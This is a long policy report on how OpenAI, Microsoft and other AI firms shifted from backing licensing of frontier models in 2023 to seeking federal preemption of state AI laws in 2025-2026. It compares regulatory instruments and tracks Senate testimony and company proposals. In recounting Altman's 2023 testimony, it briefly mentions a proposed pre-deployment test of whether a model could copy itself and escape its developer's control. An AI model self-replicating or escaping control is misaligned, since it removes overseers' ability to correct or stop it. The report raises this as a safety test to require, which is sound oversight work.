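# How AI companies moved from asking for licensing in 2023 to campaigning against state AI laws in 2025

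## Licensing, preemption and the firms in question

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have given the US government conflicting advice on how to regulate them. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft told the Senate that developers of the most powerful models should need a government licence. By 2025 OpenAI, Google, Meta and others were asking Washington to override state AI laws, often citing competition with China. In 2026 OpenAI again asked for mandatory national rules. Only some of these firms had built a public identity around safety, which raises the question of whether they were more likely than the others to keep their earlier positions.

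The dispute is about frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Legislators set a capability threshold to define which models a rule covers. Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, so they usually approximate it by the amount of computation used in training, and the common figure is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Such a threshold can cover no models at first. In mid-2024, *Certified Safe*, a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, noted that no existing model had crossed the threshold in the federal reporting rules of the time.

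### A ladder of instruments

"Regulation" covers at least four burdens on a developer, which from lightest to heaviest are voluntary commitments, mandatory disclosure, mandatory testing or audit, and licensing or another form of pre-release approval. A hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue has spent $15 billion on AI over the past three years. It plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to start selling it on 1 September.

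Under voluntary commitments, the company might submit the model for testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. It might also publish its own test results. A White House order of June 2026 set up an arrangement of this type. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, certain developers share models with the government for security assessment before release. A company that declines breaks no law, and the model goes on sale on 1 September whatever the tests find.

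Mandatory disclosure adds paperwork, with penalties for failing to comply. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws of this sort, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The company would have to publish a safety framework explaining which catastrophic risks it tests for, how it protects the model from theft and who decides on release. By 1 September it would also have to publish a report on the new model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Afterwards it would have to report serious safety incidents. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, and New York and Illinois can fine one up to $3 million for a repeated violation. Officials could not block the release under these rules. Registration also belongs at this level, because a developer must notify the government of a covered model but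 doesn't need permission.

With mandatory testing or audit, an outsider examines the model or the company. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a framework centred on a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI would test the imagined model over the summer but could not block its sale, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute objects that this requirement constrains companies only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

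An audit examines the company's conduct more than any single model. The most developed federal example is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (a California Republican) and Lori Trahan (a Massachusetts Democrat) introduced in July 2026. The imagined company falls in the bill's highest tier, which covers developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). It would register, be audited yearly on whether it follows its own framework, and retain a private "independent verification organization" that could see its unredacted records at any time. The Commerce Department would license these verifiers but not models, so the word "licensing" can mislead in discussions of the bill.

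Who should do the checking is disputed. In a June 2026 paper on an earlier draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a private market that does not yet exist. Senate talks on a separate bill in September 2026 involved the same dispute, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarised a Reuters report.

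Under licensing, by contrast, the company may not proceed until the government agrees. *Certified Safe* bases its scheme on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft designs. The imagined company would apply before training, submitting a timetable, a forecast of the model's abilities and security measures for the regulator to verify. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal release and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If they satisfied every requirement, the regulator would issue a document stating the conditions of sale. The company could not count on the 1 September date. The Food and Drug Administration, the other US agency usually cited as a precedent, takes six to ten months to review a new drug application after the trials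 are over.

The reason for starting so early is that a model could be stolen before any check at the point of sale. Anyone who steals its weights, the file of numbers that determines its behaviour, has in effect trained the model. *Certified Safe* also acknowledges the scheme's main weaknesses. Regulators would need a complete list of safety requirements and reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one, and the paper counts both among the major unsolved challenges. A computation threshold may also cover models that are perfectly safe.

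A government power to suspend AI models can look like licensing, but it is weaker. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill ties to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. The company could therefore sell its model until the government made a case for stopping it, whereas under a licence the company would have to make its own case before selling. Senate negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models and a duty on developers to design against catastrophic risks, but they had published no text, and it was unclear whether companies would need approval before selling a model.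 A company that says it accepts government power over dangerous models could mean either licensing or a power to suspend.

### Federal preemption

States can also impose all of these burdens unless federal law stops them. Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, with or without a federal standard in its place. *Federal Preemption*, a legal primer for Congress (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), traces it to the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which places federal law above state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, with a clause that names what it displaces. Courts can also infer preemption in three situations: federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves the states no room, as in nuclear safety; a firm cannot comply with both sets of rules; or a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. In each case, judges ask what Congress intended. The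 Supreme Court has sometimes presumed, though inconsistently, that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over matters such as health and safety.

This is why preemption takes an act of Congress. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority that Congress has given it. A president can tell federal officials to sue states or attach conditions to funding, as Donald Trump did in an executive order of December 2025, but cannot repeal a state statute. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2025 that preemption "will require an act of Congress", in a footnote to the same submission that asked the White House for it. A company's reading of the Constitution does not bind judges, but the National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025), written days before the executive order, predicted that opponents would quote the footnote in court.

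Preemptive federal laws differ in how much state law they leave in force. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states require more, while a ceiling also stops them from requiring more. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The 72-hour rules would survive if Congress set a 15-day floor, but a 15-day ceiling would override them and give a developer in New York 12 more days to report.

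Congress had both designs in front of it in late 2026. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November, which Jacobs called "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling on transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It would bar states from imposing "new" duties in those areas, though Trahan's summary names the existing California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets. Outside those areas, the bill has a savings clause that shields from preemption laws of general application, rules for those who use or deploy AI, protections for minors and the states' own purchasing. Such clauses matter because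 courts can find implied preemption even in a statute with an express preemption clause, as Adkins and colleagues point out.

A moratorium bars states from passing or enforcing certain AI laws for a fixed period, while a replacement standard substitutes federal duties for the state ones. The ten-year moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most laws restricting AI models and automated decision systems, and it offered no federal safety standard for frontier models in exchange. The Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, combined the two devices. It would have preempted state laws for three years and created federal duties on disclosure, incident reporting and audit, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A time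 limit is therefore weak evidence of how friendly a proposal is to developers, and it is more useful to look at what they would have to do while the state laws are suspended.

The scope of such a clause is hard to define. The June draft covered only state laws on the "development" of AI models, which it defined to cover a developer's acts before deployment, as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that this would be much less clear if the same law required changes to how a company trains or tests the model behind the chatbot. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who favours preemption, foresaw the difficulty in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). He suggested preempting only state rules on frontier models and leaving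 uses of AI to the states, and said Congress could do this with or without federal standards.

### Six companies and two meanings of "safety-branded"

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its charter commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service. In public, Microsoft talks about "responsible AI", its set of internal standards for products. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021. Anthropic describes itself as an AI safety and research company and argues that developers who worry about the technology should be among those building the most advanced systems.

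Google builds its Gemini models at its Google DeepMind laboratory and describes its approach to AI as bold and responsible. Meta became known for Llama, a family of models whose weights anyone could download. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that open models are safer because more people can scrutinise them. Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of Grok, in 2023. His unusual safety claim is that an AI built to seek the truth and be curious about the universe would want humanity to survive.

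All six firms say something about safety, but a safety-branded developer is one that presents AI safety as a founding purpose or main distinction. Only Anthropic fits a narrow definition, under which safety must be the main thing that sets the firm apart from its rivals. A wide definition also includes OpenAI, and perhaps Google DeepMind and xAI, because it requires only that concern about advanced AI was part of the reason for founding the firm. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and Musk signed a separate open letter that year calling for a pause in training the largest models. Signing is not enough to make a firm safety-branded, though, since Microsoft's chief technology officer also signed the 2023 statement.

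Both definitions have drawbacks. The narrow one includes only Anthropic, so any pattern it shows may be specific to that firm. The wide one allows comparison within the group but includes a doubtful case in Google DeepMind, whose parent company speaks for it in Washington. Neither definition is based on conduct. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 newspaper report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to hurry its tests to meet a launch date. Even if that report is right, OpenAI still belongs in the wide group, because branding is what a firm says about itself.

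### Five questions for every statement

Company statements on regulation are often vague, and two firms that both ask for "a federal framework" may want opposite things. Five questions make the statements comparable.

1. Which instrument does the company want: licensing, testing or audit, disclosure, or voluntary commitments?
2. Who would enforce it?
3. Which level of government would make the rule?
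4. What would happen to state law?
5. What reason does the company give?

Two arguments come up repeatedly. The patchwork argument is that many differing state laws would be too costly or confusing to follow. The race argument is that regulation would slow US developers and let China take the lead in AI. Roberts made both in 2025, citing more than 781 AI bills pending in state legislatures and the progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

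The FRONTIER Act shows why the five questions have to stay separate. It relies on disclosure, registration and audits, with an emergency power to suspend models. Its federal rules displace state law on three subjects, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte justified with the patchwork argument. But state attorneys general could opt in to enforce the federal rules alongside the US attorney general, so a state could lose the power to write its own rules on these subjects and still take a developer to court. Companies seldom answer all five questions at once, and their omissions can matter as much as their answers, especially when a firm asks for preemption without naming the duties that would follow.

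### Timeline, November 2022 to December 2026

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 16 May 2023: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorses licensing before a Senate subcommittee.
- 21 July 2023: Seven companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and Meta, make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- 7 September 2023: Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley propose a licensing regime in their framework for a US AI Act.
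- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which includes reporting duties for developers of the largest models.
- May 2024: Colorado becomes the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a frontier safety bill.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 13 March 2025: OpenAI asks the White House for preemption of state AI laws.
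- 8 May 2025: Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testify before the Senate Commerce Committee.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate removes the proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, California's frontier disclosure law.
- November 2025: Republicans in Congress revive the preemption push, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reports.
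- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws, and New York enacts its own frontier law, the RAISE Act.
- June 2026: The White House sets up voluntary pre-release testing, and Obernolte and Trahan publish the draft Great American AI Act.
- 23 July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, by the record in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).
- September 2026: Reuters reports Senate talks on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.
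- By October 2026: Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI law.
- 19 November 2026: Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline the SAFE AI Act, and Trahan releases a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, an event that Targeted News Service recorded.
- Early December 2026: Congress has still not enacted a frontier AI law or a preemption clause.

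## Senate testimony in 2023 and 2025

Sam Altman and Brad Smith each testified to the Senate in 2023, then testified together in May 2025. In 2023 both spoke to a Judiciary subcommittee whose chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted Congress to write rules for AI. In 2025 they spoke to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened the hearing by attacking the AI policies of Joe Biden and the European Union.

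The witnesses in May and September 2023 swore an oath, while Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of the 2025 hearing includes none. The difference has limited importance, because an oath exposes a witness to prosecution for lying about facts, and a preference about regulation is almost impossible to prove false. Testimony shows what position a company's leader was prepared to defend in public, in front of people who could act on it, but not whether he wanted the law he recommended or expected Congress to pass it.

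### Altman in May 2023

Altman gave the subcommittee three versions of his proposal for the hearing of 16 May 2023, and they differ in strength.

The written proposal is the mildest. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman advised the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", along with incentives to comply. He did not say where the threshold should be or which agency should apply it. Because he wrote "or", Congress could have chosen registration alone and given no one the power to refuse a model. He still wanted developers of the most powerful models to test them internally and externally before release and publish the results, and he presented licensing or registration as the way to ensure they did. A broad range of experts would write the standards and keep them up to date.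 He also asked policymakers to think about licensing on a global scale, perhaps with an intergovernmental body to oversee it.

In his spoken opening statement, Altman dropped registration. He said government intervention would be critical to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models. As an example, he suggested that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" above a capability threshold, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The Associated Press report by O'Brien (2023), *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*, opened with his remark about intervention, though the headline's "pleads" is stronger than anything in the opening statement.

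The strongest version came in reply to Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who asked the witnesses which reforms they would enact if the choice were theirs. Altman's answer, which appears in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), had three parts:

- A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
- The government would set safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. One example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.
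- Independent experts, from outside both the company and the agency, would audit whether the model complied.

Altman was now proposing full licensing, without registration alone as an alternative, and he no longer hedged with "might consider". Although he was improvising, and one could argue that OpenAI had committed itself only to the written text, he was testifying under oath as chief executive, and his opening statement had already moved in the same direction.

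### Smith and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Shortly before the hearing of 12 September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework for legislation, which gave companies a proposal to react to. Blumenthal summarised it at the hearing, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). Companies developing high-risk AI would need a licence, and an independent oversight body with AI expertise would administer the law alongside existing agencies. Developers would have to be open about their models' limits and uses, give researchers access to data, and tell people when they were dealing with AI. They would be liable when their products violated privacy or civil rights or endangered the public. The framework also aimed to stop China, Russia and other adversaries from using AI to interfere in American democracy.

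Blumenthal wanted private lawsuits as well as federal enforcement. He and Hawley had both been state attorneys general, and Blumenthal praised the enforcement powers of that office. So the main licensing proposal of 2023 came from senators who saw the states as useful enforcers. Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of the year. Kennedy was right about the timing: he thought Congress was nowhere near ready to write a good bill and expected small steps.

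Smith supported the framework with few reservations. "Let's require licenses for advanced AI models and uses in high-risk scenarios," he told the senators, and he asked for an independent agency to oversee them. When Blumenthal asked whether licensing would be enough, Smith said it was indispensable in some high-risk cases but not enough by itself. He compared the requirement to a driver's license. "You can't drive a car until you get a license," he said, and a company likewise could not make a model or application available "until you pass through that gate".

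The comparison with driving licences is slightly inexact. A driver earns a licence once and can then take any number of trips, whereas Smith was describing a check on each model or application, which is closer to certifying aircraft designs. In his summary, Blumenthal spoke of licensing companies, which is closer to how driving licences work.

His written testimony is more detailed. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), Smith argued that most AI models did not need new legislation, but that the risks of the most capable ones were too important, and too little understood, to leave to self-regulation alone. Congress should therefore consider a licensing regime for developers of frontier models. To hold a licence, a developer might have to:

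- notify the government before a large training run
- assess the model for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities
- have internal and external experts test it extensively before release
- accept controls on how it deploys the model, depending on the risk
- monitor the model after release

Smith also wanted operators of AI data centres to be licensed. An operator would have to meet standards for physical security and cybersecurity, and know who its customers were. It would also have to be able to shut off AI systems that ran critical infrastructure such as the power grid. He compared this "safety brake" to the device that catches a lift when its cable fails. His testimony cites a blueprint Microsoft published in May 2023, which contained many of these ideas.

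Smith qualified his support, warning that licensing could affect open-source models and that many important details remained to be settled. He did not want a single agency to handle everything, and said, for example, that the Food and Drug Administration should continue to approve new drugs even when AI had helped make them. Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the design of the licensing scheme. It would have needed the data-centre licence itself, but a company of its size could meet the conditions more easily than a new entrant could. Supporting licensing was therefore not necessarily a sacrifice, though this doesn't show that Smith's support was insincere.

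### IBM, Anthropic and Nvidia in 2023

The AI industry did not agree on licensing even in 2023. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified beside Altman and asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself". The strictest rules would cover the uses with the greatest risks to people. Companies would have to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, assess its effects, including bias. No one would need permission to build a model. SecurityWeek noted that Montgomery also disagreed with the proposals for an AI regulator, which Altman and the third witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, supported.

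Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a middle position. He made three recommendations at the hearing on 25 July 2023, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I.* First, he asked the government to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the model weights on developers' servers. Second, he asked for a testing and auditing regime that would require new and more powerful models to pass a set of safety tests before public release. Outside parties and the government's national security experts would conduct some of these tests. Third, he asked for money to improve the science of testing because it was immature, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, oversee the process.

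Amodei did not ask for licensing in any of his three proposals. He did not propose that developers need permission to train a model, or that an agency issue and withdraw licences. But a test that a model must pass before release is a form of pre-release approval if the government judges the result, and it would affect a company waiting to launch a product in much the same way as a licence. His request therefore went further than mandatory testing alone. It overlapped with the second part of Altman's answer to Kennedy but not the first.

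William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, which designs the chips on which most AI models run, testified with Smith in September 2023. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing, but he described uncontrollable artificial general intelligence as science fiction. He also told the senators that no nation or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development, and that other countries would build and sell AI systems with or without American components. This argument from foreign competition was far more common two years later. Altman and Smith also mentioned American leadership in their prepared testimony, but neither used it as a reason against licensing. Both wanted allied or international rules alongside licensing.

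### The hearing of 8 May 2025

At the 2025 hearing, titled "Winning the AI Race", Altman and Smith testified with Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, and Michael Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI.

Altman's written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), contains no proposal for regulation. Most of it is about the benefits of AI and the infrastructure needed to supply it, including Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project. Altman discussed risk briefly, writing that AI would not reach its full potential unless it was safe and that OpenAI therefore tested its models relentlessly. He also predicted that artificial general intelligence would arrive during President Trump's time in office.

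#### Prior approval

Cruz told the witnesses that "standards" was often a code word for regulation, and that California's SB 1047 would have created "essentially a California DMV for AI model registration". He then asked how much it would hurt America's chances of winning the race to follow the EU and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI".

"I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. Su and Smith agreed, and Smith added that the country should be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", including at state level, because they would slow innovation. In 2023, Smith had used the driving licence to explain why the government should approve AI models in advance. In 2025, he sided with Cruz, who used the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the office that issues driving licences in California, as an insult.

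Some accounts of Altman's answer make it broader than it was. In an introduction to the transcript, Lima-Strong wrote that Altman had called it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release. But Cruz had asked about government approval. A law that made companies test their own models and publish the results would not fit Cruz's description, and Altman did not reject such a law.

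#### NIST and technical standards

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, asked about a milder measure and requested a yes or no answer: "Do we need NIST to set standards?" Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

The apparent reluctance to accept even light government involvement is less striking in context. NIST does not license anything, and its standards are normally voluntary, but Cantwell went on to compare the standards she had in mind to HTTP and HTML, the shared formats that let computers exchange web pages. Such standards make products work together, and a firm can doubt that a government body should write them without opposing safety rules. Altman explained later that he was nervous about setting standards too early, but was content for the government to adopt them once the industry had worked them out. Smith held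 a similar view, describing NIST as a place where standards go for adoption and seldom where they begin.

#### State laws

Neither Altman nor Smith took a position on federal preemption in his prepared testimony in 2023. OpenAI had asked the White House for preemption by May 2025, when Altman defended the idea before the Senate. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked him how a patchwork of state rules would affect American competitiveness. He said it would be "quite bad" and that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules, and he asked for "one federal framework that is light touch". Lummis then invited the other witnesses to disagree, and none did.

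At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked the witnesses whether they would support "a 10 year learning period on states issuing comprehensive AI regulation", or some other form of preemption. This was close to the moratorium that Congress debated over the following weeks. Altman answered cautiously, beginning with "I'm not sure what a 10 year learning period means" before welcoming a single light-touch federal approach. Smith said many details remained open, but thought it would help the industry if the federal government took the lead, especially on "product safety and pre-release reviews". Neither man explicitly endorsed a ten-year ban on state laws, and neither objected that Cruz's question included nothing to replace the laws that states would lose.

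#### China

Both witnesses thought the United States was ahead of China, but not far ahead. Altman wanted more infrastructure and sensible regulation "that does not slow us down". He told Cruz that DeepSeek, whose model had alarmed investors that January, was not a huge deal.

Smith argued that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted would win the AI race, since 78% of people live in neither China nor the United States. On this view, the race is not always a reason to oppose regulation, because foreign customers have to trust what they buy. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican whose questions the transcript prints under Cruz's name, asked whether other countries would set their own standards if America set none. Smith pointed to privacy, where Europe legislated, the United States did not, and most sizeable American companies came to follow European law at home too.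 "You must do something," he concluded, and recommended a lightweight approach.

#### The question nobody asked

No senator asked Altman or Smith what he had recommended in 2023. Altman mentioned his earlier appearance twice, once to recall how new ChatGPT had been and once to describe how programming had changed since, but he did not mention licensing. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was well placed to raise the subject because she had attended both the May and September hearings in 2023. She asked Altman if he favoured a risk-based approach to regulation, and he said he did. Senators could still send written questions until 15 May, with answers due two weeks later.

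### Testing the charge of reversal

The charge against Altman is simple. In 2023 he told senators to create an agency that would approve powerful models, and in 2025 he told them that government approval would be a disaster. Smith is open to the same charge, although he attracts less of it. The answers look like this when set against the same five questions:

| | Altman, 2023 | Altman, 2025 | Smith, 2023 | Smith, 2025 |
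|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Licensing or registration (written); licence, tests and audits (to Kennedy) | "Some policy", light touch and based on risk | Licences for frontier models, high-risk uses and AI data centres | Standards and pre-release reviews, without pre-approval |
| Enforcer | New agency (to Kennedy) | None named | Independent agency, plus existing ones | None named |
| Level of government | National, with international cooperation | Federal | Federal, with international cooperation | Federal |
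| State law | No position in prepared testimony | One federal framework instead of 50 | No position in prepared testimony | Federal lead; no pre-approval by states |
| Main reason | Risks of more powerful models | Speed and competitiveness | Self-regulation is not enough | Innovation and adoption abroad |

Altman's best defence is the wording of the question. Cruz, who was hostile to regulation, tied prior approval to Europe and to the word "heavy-handed". Someone who wanted a narrow licence for a few extremely capable models could honestly agree that a broad European-style process would be disastrous. Altman explained his answer by listing what developers need, namely computing power, algorithms and data, and he said little about approval. He warned about rules on training data, a shortage of American chips, and obstacles to building products people want.

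The rest of the hearing makes this defence hard to sustain. Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked what had gone wrong in Europe, and Altman complained of the "long process before a model can go out". He expected OpenAI to have quite safe models that it could not offer in such places, leaving users there months behind. He was objecting to waiting for permission, but any licensing scheme involves some waiting, including the one he had described to Kennedy.

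Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, then remarked that nobody, even on the Democratic side, was proposing European-style pre-approval, and asked Altman whether self-regulation was sufficient. A supporter of narrow licensing could have distinguished it from pre-approval here. Altman answered that some policy was good but could easily go too far. He used air travel as an example, since passengers trust an aircraft without testing it themselves. They trust it partly because of government certification, on which *Certified Safe* modelled its licensing scheme, but Altman did not mention certification.

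Altman did offer Schatz something close to an explanation for the change, saying he had "learned more about how the world works" and was now "more afraid that it could go too far". Two years of watching governments write AI rules might be a good reason to change his mind, but he named no law or event that had persuaded him. In 2023 he had justified regulation by the growing power of AI models, and in 2025 he expected artificial general intelligence within four years, so by his own account the reason for a licence had become stronger. The obvious argument against a licence is Chinese competition, but he had just played down the most famous example of it.

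Some of the apparent change may come from the settings. Altman's 2025 answer can be defended on the grounds that Cruz asked a loaded question, but Blumenthal's 2023 hearing also favoured one kind of answer. If Altman was telling Cruz what Cruz wanted to hear, he may have done the same with Blumenthal, in which case neither answer is a good guide to what Altman believed. Marcus raised a related doubt in 2023, with Altman sitting beside him. He recalled that OpenAI had promised to work for humanity without needing to make money, pointed out that it was now largely beholden to Microsoft, and observed that "missions drift". This is a reason to be suspicious of company statements in general, including both the call for licensing and the retreat from it.

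How large Altman's reversal looks depends on which of his 2023 statements one compares with his 2025 testimony. He proposed prior approval in his answer to Kennedy, and his 2025 answer to Cruz contradicts that unless one assumes qualifications he never stated. His written testimony in 2023, however, would have allowed registration instead of licensing, and nothing he told the Commerce Committee in 2025 rules out a duty to notify the government. Compared with the written testimony, he had retreated a long way, from specific duties to general approval of "some policy", but had not quite contradicted himself.

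Smith's position on licensing changed more clearly than Altman's. In 2023 he had supported licensing both in speech and in writing, listed conditions that a licensee might have to meet, and described self-regulation as inadequate. In 2025 he objected to "pre-approval requirements", using the phrase himself without Cruz's references to Europe or heavy hands. Yet he kept more of his earlier programme than Altman did. His closing answer to Cruz is compatible with mandatory testing, one step below licensing, because a federal pre-release review need not include a power to refuse. He also kept a version of his proposed licence for data centres. When Cruz asked what should replace Biden's limits on chip exports, Smith proposed allowing the most advanced chips to go abroad if a trusted provider ran the data centre, met physical and cybersecurity standards, and had controls to keep out the Chinese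 military. In 2023 he had wanted similar conditions for AI data centres at home.

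## The companies' own proposals for regulation, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, the companies' published proposals moved from licensing to disclosure and voluntary testing, then part of the way back towards licensing. The proposals are not binding, and a company can ask for a law that it does not expect Congress to pass. But they show which kind of regulation each company preferred when no committee chairman was leading it towards an answer. Their ambiguities are also harder to excuse than those in Senate testimony, because the company chose the subject and had time to settle the wording.

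### Licensing in 2023

The most complete company plan for licensing is Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), published on 25 May, nine days after Altman's first Senate hearing. Microsoft explicitly endorsed Altman's call for licensing and supported a new regulator to run the scheme.

Microsoft divided the AI business into three layers and proposed different rules for each. For the top layer, applications such as ChatGPT or a bank's lending software, it mostly wanted governments to enforce existing laws. For example, a bank may not discriminate against mortgage applicants, whether or not it uses AI. Microsoft quoted with approval a white paper Google had published the week before, which said existing regulators should extend their rules to AI. Microsoft wanted new law only for the two lower layers, the most capable models and the data centres that train and run them.

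The licence would cover only a small number of models at or beyond the existing frontier. Microsoft acknowledged that these would be hard to identify. It considered training computation a workable but imperfect measure of capability, which would become less reliable as developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation. It suggested starting with a computation threshold and soon replacing it with a list of abilities that matter for safety and security.

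Smith's Senate testimony that September repeated most of the conditions for a licence. For a company that wanted to start selling a new model on 1 September, they would have fitted together roughly like this:

1. The company notifies the regulator before it begins a large training run.
2. It trains the model in a licensed data centre, which may be its own or a supplier's. Besides meeting the security standards that Smith described to the Senate, the operator may have to comply with export controls.
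3. The operator helps the regulator confirm that the developer holds the right licences. It might also report any use of computing power that looks like a large training run, which would expose a developer that had skipped the first step.
4. The company carries out the risk assessment and the internal and external tests, with several checkpoints along the way.
5. If the model meets the requirements, the regulator licenses it for permitted uses in a licensed data centre. The controls depend on the risk that remains.
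6. After release, the company monitors the model. The operator guards it against theft, shares intelligence about threats with the developer and the regulator, and for sensitive uses may have to know who the customers are.

The company could not count on 1 September, because Microsoft set no deadline for the regulator's decision.

The licence requirement would have applied only to the minority of data centres that handled highly capable models or ran AI that controlled critical infrastructure. The first group included the site near Des Moines, Iowa, where Microsoft had built a supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips for OpenAI's exclusive use. To identify AI that controlled critical infrastructure, Microsoft suggested looking for systems that affect large networks, direct physical equipment, act with some autonomy and could do harm on a large scale. Software that balanced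 the electricity grid might qualify, but an electricity company's customer-service chatbot would not. The company could run the grid software in its own building if it obtained a licence.

Data centres were the practical place to control AI development because nobody could train a frontier model without a great deal of specialised hardware. Controlling them was less effective once training had finished. Microsoft conceded that moving a model's weights across a border was trivial, so it wanted countries to cooperate on licensing. Its licensing proposals took no position on state law. Microsoft said it wanted licensing because developers could not fully predict what their most capable models would do, and society should not depend on developers' self-restraint.

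OpenAI had made a more ambitious proposal three days earlier. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever, said they thought the world would eventually need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, for AI systems far more capable than those then in existence. Above a threshold of capability or computing power, this authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The leading developers might also agree to limit how fast the most capable systems improved each year.

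In the essay, OpenAI's leaders said that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a certain level of capability without licences or audits. As quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, they warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar". They did not say whether GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was above or below it. Altman's proposal to the Senate the previous week had seemed to cover the next few models, whereas an international inspectorate for superintelligence could be put off for years without anyone breaking a promise.

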